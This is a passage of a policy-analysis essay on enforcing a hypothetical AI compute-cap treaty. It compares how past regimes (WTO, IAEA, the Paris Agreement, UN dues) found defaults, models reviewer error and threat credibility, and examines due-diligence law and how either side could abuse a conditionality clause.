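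Iran can plausibly argue that inspection is impracticable in collapsed tunnels that inspectors cannot enter safely. That argument is weaker for the written report on its nuclear material that Iran owes the IAEA after such an attack, because Iran could file the report without admitting anybody. A better reason for withholding it is that the report could help an enemy choose targets. But the IAEA cannot tell from Iran's silence whether Iran is protecting the uranium from another strike or hiding it for a weapon.

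## Who decides that an advantaged party has failed to perform?

Iran and the European governments each declared the other in default, and the nuclear deal's dispute process never settled who was right. An AI treaty would have the same problem unless it specified who makes the *finding of failure*, the decision that a party has not performed a support duty. Drafters could assign this decision to the aggrieved state, a vote of the parties, an expert committee or a court, or they could write a numerical test that applies automatically.

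### Five deciders in practice

The United States often acts as judge in its own trade disputes. Section 301 of its Trade Act of 1974 lets it investigate whether another government has broken a trade agreement or unreasonably burdened American commerce, and then raise duties on that country's goods. The statute usually allows 12 months for an investigation, and no foreign government can stop one. WTO members have promised not to decide for themselves that another member broke WTO rules. The United States still imposed Section 301 duties on Brazil after two investigations, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026).

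The United States has used Section 301 against China, so a state that judges for itself can act against a powerful one. But Section 301 has force because many exporters depend on American customers. An excluded state in the hypothetical AI treaty could reach a finding just as quickly, but it would have much less to withhold. The other parties would also suspect it of reaching whatever finding served its interests.

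When the parties decide by vote, other governments take part in the decision. At the IAEA, a Board of Governors drawn from 35 member states decides by majority whether a country has broken its inspection agreement, and no member has a veto. In June 2011 the Board found Syria in breach over a secret reactor, by 17 votes to 6 with 11 abstentions. Israel had bombed the site in September 2007, and the finding took almost four years partly because Syria let inspectors visit only once. The Security Council, where Russia and China have vetoes, then took no action.

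The Board has never made such a finding against any of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, which decide for themselves which sites to open to inspection. In 2004 it also declined to find South Korea in breach over undeclared enrichment experiments. South Korea had reported the experiments itself and the quantities were tiny, so the leniency may have been deserved, but having friendly governments on the Board probably helped. Montreal's voting rule requires a separate majority of the donors. If an AI treaty adopted a similar rule and the leading powers formed the equivalent group, they could block a finding against themselves.

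The Paris Agreement has a committee of twelve experts who are not supposed to represent their governments. Countries' new climate pledges (NDCs) were due on 10 February 2025. By early April the committee had found that 171 parties had not filed one, according to the UNFCCC's *Annual report of the Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (2025). The committee reached this finding quickly because it only had to check a public registry.

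The consequences took much longer. According to the UNFCCC's *Report on the 17th meeting* (2026), 12 parties with overdue pledges or reports had still not answered any of the committee's letters in July 2026, and the committee's members disagreed about whether to name them. In October, 20 months after the deadline, UA.News' *Paris Agreement Committee names three countries without NDCs* reported that the committee had named the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Senegal and North Korea. Egypt, Vietnam and Argentina had not filed new pledges either, but the committee named only countries that had also ignored its letters.

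Gentle reminders may have worked reasonably well, since 163 parties had filed by 9 November 2026, according to a draft decision in the UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), though some would have filed anyway. The committee is less useful for holding donors to account. In 2025 it found that two developed countries had not submitted mandatory information on the support they gave, but the passage reporting this does not name them. The committee can ask for a missing finance report but cannot decide whether the finance was adequate. It needs a country's consent to take up serious inconsistencies in a report that the country did file.

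Courts have been more willing to rule against powerful states. China brought a WTO case in April 2018 against American duties on Chinese goods, also imposed under Section 301, and in September 2020 a panel ruled that the duties broke WTO rules. The United States appealed to the WTO's defunct Appellate Body, so the ruling never took effect. The head of the WTO's legal division counted 25 such "appeals into the void", four of them in the past year, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026). He also said that many countries choose not to appeal so that rulings can take effect.

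The United States keeps this option available by blocking new appointments to the Appellate Body, which it did for the 100th time on 25 September 2026, according to McLoone's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time* (2026). A defendant can also delay the start of a case. On 24 November the United States objected to Brazil's request for a panel on the new US tariffs, and McLoone's *US Blocks WTO Review Of Sweeping Tariffs On Brazil* (2026) reports that the WTO did not set one up. Under WTO rules, a defendant can block a panel this way only once, so if Brazil asks again, it will get its panel unless every member, including Brazil, opposes it.

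Article 19 of the UN Charter sets a numerical test. A member loses its vote in the General Assembly if its arrears equal or exceed its contributions for the previous two full years. In January 2026, the Secretary-General's spokesman said of the rule, "It's not a decision of the Secretary-General," according to China Daily. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Venezuela, which owed $38 million, had lost its vote by then.

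The United States owed nearly $2.2 billion to the UN's regular budget and still had its vote. The test for losing a vote depends on the size of each member's dues and also counts peacekeeping, so this is not necessarily favouritism. But the test is slow, since members should pay within 30 days of the annual bill and only a minority do, according to ISHR, a human rights group in Geneva. The United States paid nothing in 2025 and is fast approaching the threshold, according to casquebleu's newsletter post *Is the U.S. at risk of losing its vote at the UN?*

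The one earlier attempt to apply Article 19 to a great power went badly, and it showed that member states still have to enforce the penalty even when the arrears are clear. In 1964 the Soviet Union crossed the threshold after refusing to pay for peacekeeping operations it considered illegal. The General Assembly avoided formal votes for almost its entire session so that nobody had to decide whether the Soviet Union could vote. In August 1965 the United States stopped insisting on the penalty.

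| Decider | Example | Speed | Who can block | Record against powerful states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggrieved state | US Section 301 duties | About a year | Nobody | Used against China, by a state with a huge market |
| Vote of the parties | IAEA Board on Syria | Almost four years | A majority of those voting | No finding against the five nuclear-weapon states |
| Expert committee | Paris Agreement committee | Two months to find, 20 to name | The party concerned, if the quality of its report is at issue | Named only DR Congo, Senegal and North Korea |
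| Court or tribunal | WTO panel on US duties | 29 months | The losing party, by appealing | Ruled against the United States, without effect |
| Numerical test | UN Charter, Article 19 | Two years of arrears | The Assembly, by excusing a member or avoiding votes | Not enforced against the Soviet Union |

### What was owed, what arrived and what the shortfall caused

Disputes over performance often treat three questions as one, though each needs different evidence. Whoever judges the dispute must establish what the advantaged party owed, whether it delivered, and whether any shortfall caused the other side's failure to comply.

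Parties can dispute how much is owed even when they agree on how much was paid. In the 1990s the US Congress capped the American share of UN peacekeeping costs at 25 per cent, below what the UN charged. The cap alone had produced over a billion dollars in arrears by 2025, according to Human Rights Watch's *The UN Funding Crisis and Human Rights Work* (2026). Members of the Paris committee disagree on the more basic question of which countries owe anything. Some would rely on whether a country calls itself developed, and others on a list attached to the 1992 climate convention.

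Delivery should be easier to check, provided the treaty defines the unit, which the $100 billion climate goal did not do. In the invented treaty, the parties would have to agree whether an hour on an outdated chip counts as an accelerator-hour, and whether an hour counts if a network failure kept the excluded state from using it.

Causation is the hardest question because the decider has to estimate what a government would have done with support it did not receive. In the 1997 article *Compliance Control Mechanisms and International Environmental Obligations*, Handl observes that non-compliance may be due to a lack of capacity as much as to intentional or negligent disregard. Outsiders may be unable to tell these causes apart.

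A failure to perform also often has several causes. Countries that missed their Paris deadlines told the committee that they lacked money and had trouble getting access to funds, but they also cited poor data, staff changes, reorganised ministries, political instability and armed conflict. Suppose the leading powers send an excluded state its audit equipment four months late, the state's only two trained auditors resign in the meantime, and the state misses a data-centre audit. It might have missed the audit even if the equipment had arrived on time, or the auditors might have resigned because they had nothing to work with. The government that wants to be excused holds most of the evidence.

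Even the UN's numerical test leaves room for judgment, because the General Assembly can excuse arrears caused by "conditions beyond the control of the member". In 2021 it let Comoros, São Tomé and Príncipe, and Somalia keep their votes, while Iran and the Central African Republic lost theirs, Arab News reported. Iran said American sanctions had stopped it from transferring the money. It regained its vote that June, after the UN received a payment from Iranian funds frozen in South Korea. That partly supports Iran's explanation, but the Assembly had not excused its arrears.

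A clause can leave out the question of causation, as the WTO's trade facilitation agreement does by making a country's capacity the only test. If the only test in a clause on the AI training cap were whether the computing time arrived, the decider would have to answer only the two easier questions.

### How many findings would be wrong?

Even a careful reviewer will sometimes report a failure that did not happen, and these errors make up a larger share of the findings of failure when most deliveries are on time. Suppose the leading powers face 100 deadlines and miss 20. A reviewer who catches 90 per cent of the failures and wrongly reports 10 per cent of the successes as failures will report 18 real failures and 8 false ones. About 31 per cent of the 26 findings of failure would then be wrong.

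If two independent reviewers must agree, both will catch 81 per cent of the failures and both will wrongly report only 1 per cent of the successes. That gives 16.2 correct findings on average and 0.8 false ones, so about 5 per cent of findings are false. The price is that missed failures rise from 10 to 19 per cent. A third reviewer removes most of that cost:

| Rule for a finding | Correct findings | False findings | Share of findings that are false | Failures missed |
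|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 18 | 8 | 31% | 10% |
| Either of two | 19.8 | 15.2 | 43% | 1% |
| Both of two | 16.2 | 0.8 | 5% | 19% |
| Any two of three | 19.4 | 2.2 | 10% | 3% |

These results depend on how often the powers really fail. If they missed only 5 deadlines in 100, a single reviewer would make 4.5 correct findings and 9.5 false ones, so about two-thirds of the findings would be wrong.

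The reviewers must also be independent, which is difficult if they all read the same usage logs from a leading power's data centres. Suppose the second reviewer repeats the first one's conclusion in half of cases. The share of false findings then rises from 5 to about 20 per cent. A second source of data, such as the excluded states' own records of the jobs they ran, might therefore help more than a second panel.

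### Breakdown when nobody has cheated

Errors do further damage when a finding triggers retaliation. Edward Green and Robert Porter modelled this in a 1984 article on cartels, *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*. The firms in their model restrict output to keep the price high, but each sees only the market price, not what the others produce. Demand also changes randomly, so a low price may mean that a firm cheated or that customers bought less. Whenever the price falls below a set trigger price, all the firms raise output to the competitive level for a fixed number of periods and then go back to cooperating.

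If the firms choose the trigger and the length of the punishment well, cheating is unprofitable and nobody cheats. Price wars still break out because demand drops from time to time. Every firm can work out that the others kept to the agreement, but they go through with the price war anyway, because if they excused low prices, each firm could cheat and blame the market.

Leaving aside the discounting of future profits, the condition for honest behaviour is roughly

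G ≤ (p − q) × L

where G is the gain from cheating once, L is the loss from a punishment period, p is the chance of punishment after cheating and q is the chance of punishment after performing. In the AI treaty, L would be what a suspension costs a leading power. With one reviewer, p − q is 0.9 − 0.1, or 0.8. With two who must agree, it is 0.81 − 0.01, which is also 0.8. If a power could save $40 million by skipping a delivery, a suspension would have to cost it at least $50 million under either rule.

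The two rules therefore deter equally well, but they carry very different risks of wrongful suspension for an honest power. With one delivery a year, a power that delivered everything for ten years would have a 65 per cent chance of at least one wrongful suspension under a single reviewer, and about a 10 per cent chance under two reviewers who must agree.

Unlike the firms in the model, states can ask why a delivery appears to be missing and inspect the records before anyone retaliates. That makes a hearing before suspension valuable even if everyone is acting in good faith. But if the parties excuse every shortfall that comes with a plausible story, they will encourage cheating, just as a cartel would if it forgave every low price.

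### Who should have to prove what?

In international courts, the party that asserts a fact normally has to prove it. If courts applied this rule strictly, an excluded state would have to prove that computing time never arrived, using logs that the leading powers hold. In a 2010 case between Guinea and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the International Court of Justice accepted that the rule is not absolute, and that a public authority accused of skipping a procedure is usually better placed to show that it followed the procedure.

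The burden of proof should fall on the party that holds the evidence. A leading power should have to prove that it delivered the promised access, because it runs the data centres and can easily keep records. An excluded state that blames a missed audit on late equipment should have to prove that link, because it knows what its own ministries did. The Montreal Protocol's original 1992 procedure, UNEP's *Annex IV*, divides the burden similarly. A party that complains about another must supply corroborating information, while one that reports its own non-compliance must explain the cause.

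Who bears the burden of proof matters most when there are no usable records. Suppose the logs for 10 of 100 deliveries are missing. If the excluded states bear the burden, all 10 count as delivered, and a power that has fallen short gains by losing its logs. If the leading powers bear it, all 10 count as missed, which gives those powers a good reason to keep the logs safe. The leading powers could fairly ask for an exception where an excluded state had refused to confirm receipt.

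The decider also needs some independence from the dispute. The 1992 procedure bars any party involved in a case from helping to draft or adopt the committee's recommendations on it. A similar rule in the AI treaty would exclude both leading powers whenever the finding concerned their joint deliveries. If each of the 40 other states had received too little, the rule would exclude them too, leaving no party to decide. This is a strong argument for using outside experts.

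### What applies while the finding is pending?

If existing treaty duties continue during a review, delay benefits whoever is already getting what it wants. Brazil's exporters keep paying the American import duties while Brazil seeks a panel, and a state that loses at the WTO generally has to change its future conduct but not repay what it has collected. In the invented treaty, the 42 parties would remain under their existing terms, so the cap would still bind the excluded states. At the third-year rate, those states would go without 3.3 million hours for each month of review, or about 67 million hours if it took 20 months, as the Paris committee's process did.

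Lifting the cap as soon as a state complains would be worse. A state with 11,400 H100 chips could finish a run of 10^25 operations in about ten days at the rate Scher and colleagues assume, and could go well past the cap within a month. It would already have the model by the time the reviewers rejected its complaint.

A court can sometimes protect the parties in the meantime. The International Court of Justice may order provisional measures within days, and it ruled in 2001 that such orders are binding. The case concerned two German brothers, the LaGrands, whom Arizona had sentenced to death. In March 1999, the Court had ordered the United States to take all measures at its disposal to delay the second brother's execution, but Arizona executed him the same day.

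The parties could instead keep the cap in force during the review but let excluded states pay any fee they owe the leading powers into escrow, and a neutral bank would release the money to whichever side won. They could also agree that the complaint succeeds if the reviewers have not decided by a deadline, say 90 days. The leading powers would then have no reason to stall. Excluded states might have one, so the countdown should pause while the complaining state withholds records that the reviewers have requested.

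## Can suspension work when the restrained activity endangers everyone?

A finding of failure helps the excluded states only if they can do something that the leading powers want to avoid. Under the invented treaty, the obvious response is to train above the cap of 10^25 operations. But if the treaty's premise is right, a state that does this to punish a broken promise also endangers itself and everyone else, including about 150 countries that never joined. The leading powers know this, so they may doubt that the state would go ahead.

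### Two tests for a threat

A threat is *credible* if the state that makes it would gain more than it would suffer by carrying it out. It *deters* if the leading powers expect to lose more from a default than they save by it:

p × L > C

Here p is the chance that suspension follows a default, L is how much the suspension harms the leading powers, and C is how much they give up by keeping their promises. The examples below use arbitrary units and cover only dealings between the leading powers and one excluded state.

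If that state resumes dangerous training, it gains 4, perhaps in technology and military strength, but suffers 6, mostly from its own share of the danger, so it ends up 2 worse off. The leading powers might lose 50, but if they expect the state to hold back, p is close to zero. Their expected loss, p × L, is then also close to zero, and the threat does almost nothing to deter them.

Suppose the treaty also obliges excluded states to enforce the patents and copyrights of AI companies from the leading powers. A state that suspends this duty gains 2 because local companies can copy software without paying, and loses 0.5 because some investors leave. It comes out 1.5 ahead, so its threat to suspend is credible. The leading powers lose 5 if it does. If they lose 3 by providing the promised access, they break even when a missed promise has a 60 per cent chance of leading to suspension, since 0.6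 × 5 = 3. If the chance is higher, they lose less by keeping the promise than by breaking it.

Sixty per cent is a demanding standard when reviewers make mistakes. With the single reviewer from the earlier example, a default raises the chance of a finding by only 80 percentage points, so the state would have to act on at least three-quarters of the findings (0.8 × 0.75 × 5 = 3). A government that often overlooked a shortfall in return for some other favour would soon fall below three-quarters.

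Whether a state expects to gain from dangerous training depends on how dangerous it believes the training is. A government that considers the danger exaggerated might put the harm to itself at 2 instead of 6, and would then expect to gain by going ahead. The threat to go ahead is therefore most believable from the governments that take the treaty's premise least seriously. This gives every excluded state a reason to sound sceptical about AI risk, and the leading powers would have trouble telling real doubt from a bluff.

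A state might also accept a one-time loss of 2 if it secured many years of punctual deliveries. Economists have studied this possibility closely in environmental treaties, where countries face a similar choice.

### Why states forgive defaults

*A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) sets two conditions for a credible punishment under a treaty that no outside authority will enforce. Each country must prefer to carry out the punishment if the others do. The punishing countries must also prefer it as a group, because diplomats can always meet and agree to overlook the offence.

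The second condition is much harder to meet. In his model, each country that cooperates bears a cost and provides a benefit to every country, including itself. Suppose the cost is 3.5 and the benefit is 1. If four countries cooperate, each receives 4 at a cost of 3.5, so it gains 0.5. If one leaves, the other three each receive only 3 at the same cost, so they would do better to stop too. The fourth country stays because it can foresee this.

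With ten countries cooperating, each gains 6.5. If one leaves, the other nine still gain 5.5 each, which they would lose by stopping, so they continue and the country that left receives 9 without contributing. The threat to end cooperation works in the group of four, where the total gain is only 2, but fails in the group of ten, where it is 65. Barrett's general result is that a large group can sustain full cooperation only when there is little to gain from it.

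His countries are identical, as he acknowledges, while the AI treaty divides its parties into two unequal groups. His numbers therefore don't apply to the treaty, but its parties would still be tempted to renegotiate. After delivering 60 million hours instead of 100 million, the leading powers could offer another 15 million if the excluded states kept to the cap. The excluded states would probably accept, because exceeding the cap would endanger them too. The leading powers could expect the same outcome the following year, which undermines the argument that the excluded states could secure later deliveries by carrying out one punishment that also harmed themselves.

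In a later article, *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, Barrett argues that threats of small punishments are easier to believe, because deterring a larger violation takes a harsher punishment, which usually does more harm to the countries imposing it. He cites Russia's threat in the 1990s not to comply with the Montreal Protocol. The other parties hinted that they would restrict Russia's trade, and this worked. They did not need to threaten to make more CFCs themselves.

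Trade restrictions were also a believable threat because they benefited the countries that imposed them. If only some countries stopped making ozone-depleting chemicals, production would move to the others. Restricting trade with countries that kept producing them protected both a country's own industry and the ozone layer. Barrett warns that this doesn't apply everywhere, because trade restrictions often hurt the countries that impose them. An excluded state that suspends patent protection as punishment also gains something from doing so.

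### Leaving the decision to chance

A government might still use a danger that it would never choose to unleash, by creating some risk that it happens anyway. Thomas Schelling, an American economist who studied nuclear strategy, called this a threat that leaves something to chance in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980). If a man in a rowing boat tells his companion, "Row, or I'll tip the boat over and drown us both," the companion won't believe him. But if he rocks the boat so that it might tip over, the companion has a reason to row.

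Schelling also worked out how large the chance must be. He gives the opponent a payoff of 1 for getting away with a default, 0 for complying and −X for a default that brings punishment. The threat works if the chance of punishment exceeds 1/(1 + X). In the patent example, the leading powers save 3 by defaulting, but if the state then suspends, they end up 2 worse off than if they had performed. On Schelling's scale, X is therefore two-thirds, and the formula again gives 60 per cent. Schelling advises setting the chance only slightly above this minimum, since threats can fail and a larger one then does more damage.

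For dangerous training, the minimum chance of a run needed to deter default is much lower. If the leading powers would lose 50 from a run, a chance of just over 6 per cent would make their expected loss greater than the 3 they save by defaulting. The state's own expected loss would be only 0.12. A small risk of a run could therefore deter default where a promise to carry one out would not.

A government cannot easily create that risk by saying it *may* train a large model, because it can still choose not to, and the leading powers will expect it to choose safety. Schelling's threats work only if the threatener does not fully control the outcome. In his extreme example, a roulette wheel in a box spins once a day and starts a war if the wrong number comes up, and nobody can switch it off until the other side complies.

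A treaty clause that lifts the cap automatically permits a training run but does not start one, so it is not such a box. The outcome depends on chance only if the government gives up some control at home. For example, it might lift its ban on companies training large models, not knowing which of them would try. That would create a real risk if some of those companies had enough chips.

Automatic triggers also have an advantage, but four objections make them unsuitable for the training cap. Schelling notes that the more automatic a device is, the less reason the opponent has to test the threatener's resolve. If suspension follows every finding, the leading powers gain nothing by lobbying or threatening individual governments.

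The first is error. When the single reviewer described earlier monitors 100 deliveries, of which 20 fail, about 31 per cent of the reviewer's findings of failure are false. In those cases, an automatic clause would suspend the restraint and expose everyone to danger even though the delivery had arrived.

Suspending restraint could also lead to an accident before the other side complies. Schelling imagines a driver who speeds up to make an armed hitchhiker throw away his gun. The car may crash before the hitchhiker understands what the driver wants. Likewise, a company could finish a dangerous model while the leading powers were still arranging the missing deliveries. The longer they take, the more the risk accumulates. At 1 per cent a week, a rate Schelling uses as an illustration, the cumulative risk reaches 12 per cent after 90 days and 58 per cent after 20 months.

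Third, the danger may outlast the dispute. Even if training stops once the dispute is settled, any model finished in the meantime will still exist, and someone may have copied it.

Finally, the scheme endangers people who have no part in the dispute. If each of the 39 other excluded states would lose 6 from the run, a 6 per cent chance of it gives them a combined expected loss of about 14. The state would create this risk to enforce a promise that the leading powers could keep at a loss of 3.

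These objections are much weaker against an automatic suspension of patent protection. A mistaken finding would cost some companies money, but the state could restore protection and pay them back. Automatic suspension would also help the state reach the 60 per cent threshold, because it could no longer quietly let a default pass.

### Duties that survive suspension

Even a state that may lawfully suspend the cap is not free to train however it likes. Under Article 43 of the Vienna Convention, it must still fulfil any duty in the treaty that also binds it under another rule of international law. This holds whether the state relies on the Convention or on the treaty's own suspension clause, so the drafters cannot remove such a duty by making the cap conditional.

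No general rule forbids training above 10^25 operations. The duty most likely to survive suspension is the customary duty to prevent significant harm to other countries. It goes back to a 1941 award over fumes that drifted from a Canadian smelter into the United States, and the International Court of Justice set it out in its July 2025 opinion on climate change. Freshfields' *ICJ issues landmark advisory opinion on States' legal obligations* notes that the opinion is authoritative but not binding.

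According to the Court, the duty arises when there is a risk of significant harm to the environment. Whether the risk is significant depends on how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. States must then act with *due diligence*, which means they must make a serious effort with the means they have but don't have to guarantee the result. They must regulate private companies as well as public bodies, assess risks in advance, and sometimes notify and consult other countries. Scientific uncertainty doesn't excuse them from acting on plausible signs of danger.

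The Court treated treaty duties and customary duties as separate. A state that fully complies with the climate treaties probably meets most of its customary duties too. A state that stays outside the treaties and does not cooperate in an equivalent way must show that its policies satisfy those customary duties. If courts reasoned similarly about AI, a state that had suspended its cap would have to show that it was controlling the danger by other means, such as independent testing before training continued and strict security for the finished model.

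States owe these climate duties to the international community as a whole, as Gilbert + Tobin's *A landmark climate verdict* explains. This limits what a suspension clause can achieve. The parties can agree in advance not to object to a run, but they can't make that promise for the 150 or so countries outside the treaty.

### Does the duty reach AI?

The Court was discussing the environment. A model that helped someone release a dangerous pathogen might cause environmental harm, but one that crashed banks or disabled hospital computers probably would not. Lawyers who want the duty to cover AI more broadly need another basis.

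One possibility is the 1949 Corfu Channel case, which the Court cited in its climate opinion. Mines in Albanian waters had damaged British warships, and the Court held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate other states' rights. That principle also applies beyond pollution. A second possibility is human rights law. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that a state's duty to protect life covers threats from AI, including a system that nobody controls any longer. It relies on a European ruling that the duty can apply to natural disasters, and on the Inter-American Court's view that states can be responsible for serious cross-border damage originating in their territory.

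Neither route is secure. Albania must have known about the mines, but experts disagree about whether a given training run is dangerous. The human-rights argument combines rulings from two regional courts whose decisions do not bind most countries. Just Security, an American law journal, says only that international law "arguably" requires care over AI agents developed on a state's territory. Coco and de Souza Dias, in *‘Cyber Due Diligence’*, find it unclear whether due diligence is a general principle, or whether any specific rule requires it in cyberspace.

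A training run might have a very small chance of causing enormous harm. The Institut de Droit International (2025), an association of international lawyers, counts a low probability of disaster as a risk that states must prevent. But its resolution covers only the environment beyond national borders, such as the high seas. Even if the duty applied and a state broke it, victims might struggle to get compensation. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, finds the rules on responsibility and remedies for cross-border AI harm poorly developed.

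The duty probably covers physical harm from AI that a government could reasonably foresee, but it would not by itself forbid a training run slightly above the cap. The state could point out that companies in the leading powers had trained much larger models, and that the standard of care is higher for countries with greater means. The leading powers would have a good reply, because the Court accepts treaty standards as evidence of what due diligence requires, and a state that signed a treaty describing such runs as dangerous can hardly claim that it saw no risk.

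### What leverage excluded states have

The excluded states are in a much weaker position than China and India were in 1990. Those two countries could damage the ozone layer without doing anything alarming, just by letting their CFC use grow as expected. Each new refrigerator benefited its owner while the harm spread around the world, so the threat easily passed the credibility test. Barrett concludes that the hard part of the Montreal bargain was getting rich countries to pay poorer ones enough to make joining attractive.

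An excluded state, by contrast, would have to make a special effort to become dangerous. A training run at the cap is affordable. At the prices and speeds Scher and colleagues give, 1,000 H100 chips would cost about $31 million and finish the run in roughly four months. But the resulting model would have taken less computing power to train than GPT-4, a model from 2023. The leading powers might find a breach on that scale annoying but not frightening.

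A run 100 times larger would worry the leading powers more. An excluded state would need about 117,000 H100s to complete it in 100 days, costing some $3.7 billion before buildings and electricity. Barnett and Scher wrote in 2025 that frontier training takes many thousands of advanced chips, and the leading powers could stop selling them as soon as a dispute began. A few rich excluded states might already own enough chips, but most could carry out only the smaller run, which the leading powers fear least.

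The promised computing time doesn't solve this problem. If the 40 states pooled a full year's delivery of 100 million hours, they could do a run about 35 times the size of the cap. But if the hours came from data centres in the leading powers, those powers could see the run and switch it off.

Openly released models, which anyone can download and run, would weaken the threat further. If they were almost as good as the best closed models, a state would gain little by training its own, and the leading powers would lose little if it did. If they were far behind, the state's own model would be worth more, but training it would take many more chips. Barnett and Scher expect companies to openly release highly capable models if governments mostly leave them alone. A treaty that stopped such releases would make the excluded states more dependent on the promised access.

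Some excluded states could apply pressure by delaying exports instead of suspending their own restraint. The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only company that makes the machines needed to print the most advanced chips, and South Korean companies make much of the memory that AI chips use. If either country delayed exports until the leading powers provided the promised access, it would slow frontier training rather than add to the danger. The exporting country would also lose sales, so the threat would be credible only if the delay were short or the missing access valuable.

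States without such industries can still withhold patent protection or access to their markets, and two WTO disputes suggest how much leverage this gives them. In 2009 arbitrators allowed Brazil to retaliate against American cotton subsidies, in part by suspending intellectual property rights. Before Brazil did so, the United States agreed in 2010 to pay about $147 million a year into a fund for Brazilian cotton growers. In 2007 Antigua and Barbuda won a similar right, worth up to $21 million a year, in a dispute over online gambling. It is not known to have used that right, and the dispute was still unsettled years later. Brazil had a large market and could credibly threaten American companies with serious losses. Most excluded states are more like Antigua, so they would probably have to suspend the same duty together to have an effect comparable to Brazil's.

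## How could either side abuse a conditionality clause?

A state's threat to suspend a duty is most believable when the state would gain from suspending it, but that gain also gives the state a reason to look for an excuse. In the earlier example, an excluded state gains when it stops enforcing the leading powers' patents. If its software companies want to copy foreign products, its government may welcome a late delivery of computing time. Citing the other side's failure as the reason for suspending a duty the state wanted to drop anyway is *pretextual invocation*. The leading powers can abuse the clause through *minimal performance*, which means technically meeting a support duty while delivering little of value.

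Wording that stops one side from abusing the clause often makes abuse easier for the other. If excluded states may suspend their AI restraint whenever access is not "adequate", almost any government can find something inadequate. A numerical threshold, such as 100 million accelerator-hours by 31 December, would make that harder, but the leading powers could meet it with chips that are of little use to the recipients.

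### Telling a pretext from a grievance

A government may use a real failure as a pretext. The promised hours may have arrived late, but the government may have wanted to suspend its restraint for other reasons. Checking the deliveries would not reveal this, so judging the government's motive requires looking at its conduct.

The timing of a complaint gives some indication of whether it is sincere. A state that complains as soon as a deadline passes looks more sincere than one that raises a two-year-old shortfall just as its companies ask for relief from patent claims. But a slow response can also be a sign of patience, as when Iran kept to its nuclear limits for a year after the United States withdrew.

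Preparation before the missed deadline is more suspicious, especially if it is secret. A government that has already drafted a law ending patent protection may have planned to suspend its duties even if the other side delivered. Or it may have expected a default and sensibly prepared for one, which was one possible explanation for North Korea's early enrichment work. A public warning is easier to defend than secret preparation because it gives the other side a chance to deliver.

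The best evidence of whether a state wanted the computing time is how it responds to a remedy. If the leading powers offer all 40 million missing hours, plus some extra for the delay, a state that wanted the time has little reason to refuse. But a refusal is only good evidence if the offer was a good one. A state could reasonably turn down hours that it must use within a week, and the leading powers might make such an offer just to make the state look bad for refusing.

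### Four filters and their side effects

Drafters can require proof of effort, as the Montreal Protocol does by requiring a country to show that it took "all practicable steps". This works for duties that cost money. For a duty such as enforcing patents, drafters could instead require the state to show that it promptly asked for the missing hours and used those it received.

Requiring *proof of cause* works for a missed data-centre audit, because late equipment can prevent an audit. It doesn't work for patent enforcement, which a state can continue without any computing time. A strict causation test would therefore block nearly every suspension of the duty to enforce patents, whether the grievance was honest or not, and the leading powers could break their access promises with little risk of losing that enforcement.

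Proportionality limits what a state can gain from a pretext, but it can also weaken deterrence. In the earlier example, a leading power saved $40 million by skipping a delivery. Because reviewers make mistakes, a suspension had to cost that power at least $50 million to deter it. A clause that limited the response to the $40 million saved would leave defaulting profitable.

The Vienna Convention requires both sides to perform a treaty in good faith. This duty is a useful fallback in extreme cases, but international courts rarely infer bad faith without strong evidence, so a government that keeps its real motive out of its official letters will usually avoid such a finding.

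### Making suspension cost something

Trade negotiators have faced a similar problem since the 1940s. Most trade agreements contain an escape clause, which lets a government temporarily protect an industry from imports without leaving the agreement. In *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, Rosendorff and Milner (2001) modelled how large the penalty for using one should be.

In their model, two countries promise to keep trade barriers low. Political pressure from domestic companies changes unpredictably, so the gain from raising barriers, B, is small in some periods and large in others. A government can keep its promise, break it, or use the escape clause, which carries a penalty, k, but lets cooperation resume in the next period. If it breaks the promise, cooperation ends for good. The largest penalty it would accept to prevent that is K, the value it places on future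 cooperation.

Suppose a government that breaks the agreement loses cooperation worth 6 (K), while one that uses the escape clause gives up k. If k is 1, the government escapes whenever it would gain 1 or more, perhaps almost every year, and the agreement restrains very little. If k is 4, it keeps its promise in ordinary years and escapes in difficult ones. If k is 8, a government that would gain 7 by raising barriers breaks the agreement, because it would give up 7 by keeping its promise and 8 by escaping, but loses only 6 by breaking the agreement.

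A government that uses an escape clause openly gives something up in return, so an international body only has to confirm that it has done so and tell the other parties. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's predecessor, a government that used the escape clause had to negotiate compensation with the exporters it had harmed or accept equivalent retaliation.

Governments could also protect an industry without owing compensation, by alleging that foreign companies were selling at unfairly low prices and imposing antidumping duties. Rosendorff and Milner report more than 2,000 uses of antidumping rules worldwide since 1970. Under the American escape clause, by contrast, there were 92 cases between 1975 and 1990, and 13 industries won relief. These counts cover different places and periods, but they fit the model's prediction that governments prefer the cheaper route.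 A conditionality clause resembles antidumping in that a state avoids owing compensation for suspending its duties by accusing someone else.

Copying the escape-clause cost directly would be unfair. In the trade model, a government pays for relief from its own domestic pressures, whereas an excluded state with a genuine grievance would pay because somebody else had failed to deliver. A fixed charge would also weigh more heavily on a poor state than on a rich one. After years of unreliable deliveries, an excluded state would value future cooperation less, so a charge that others could tolerate might drive it out of the treaty. The model does not address these differences because its two countries are identical.

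A refundable deposit would be fairer. Suppose a state deposits $1 million with its complaint and forfeits the money only if the reviewer finds no default. If the reviewer is right 90 per cent of the time, a state with a genuine complaint would lose $100,000 on average, and one that invented the default would lose $900,000. The deposit would have to be smaller for poor states, which might otherwise be unable to complain. It would not deter a state from using a real default as a pretext, since the reviewer would correctly uphold the complaint and return the money.

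*Enforcement, Private Political Pressure and the GATT/WTO Escape Clause* (Bagwell and Staiger, 2004) examines trade agreements in which each government has private information about the political pressure it faces. Pretexts raise a similar problem, because only the suspending government knows how much it wanted to drop the duty before the other side defaulted.

### A technology-transfer duty that was easy to meet

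TRIPS, the WTO's agreement on intellectual property, is the best-documented case of suspected minimal performance. It obliges members to protect patents, copyrights and trademarks. The least developed countries asked for help with technology in return. Under Article 66.2, developed members "shall provide incentives to enterprises and institutions in their territories" to encourage technology transfer to these countries, with the aim of creating a "sound and viable technological base".

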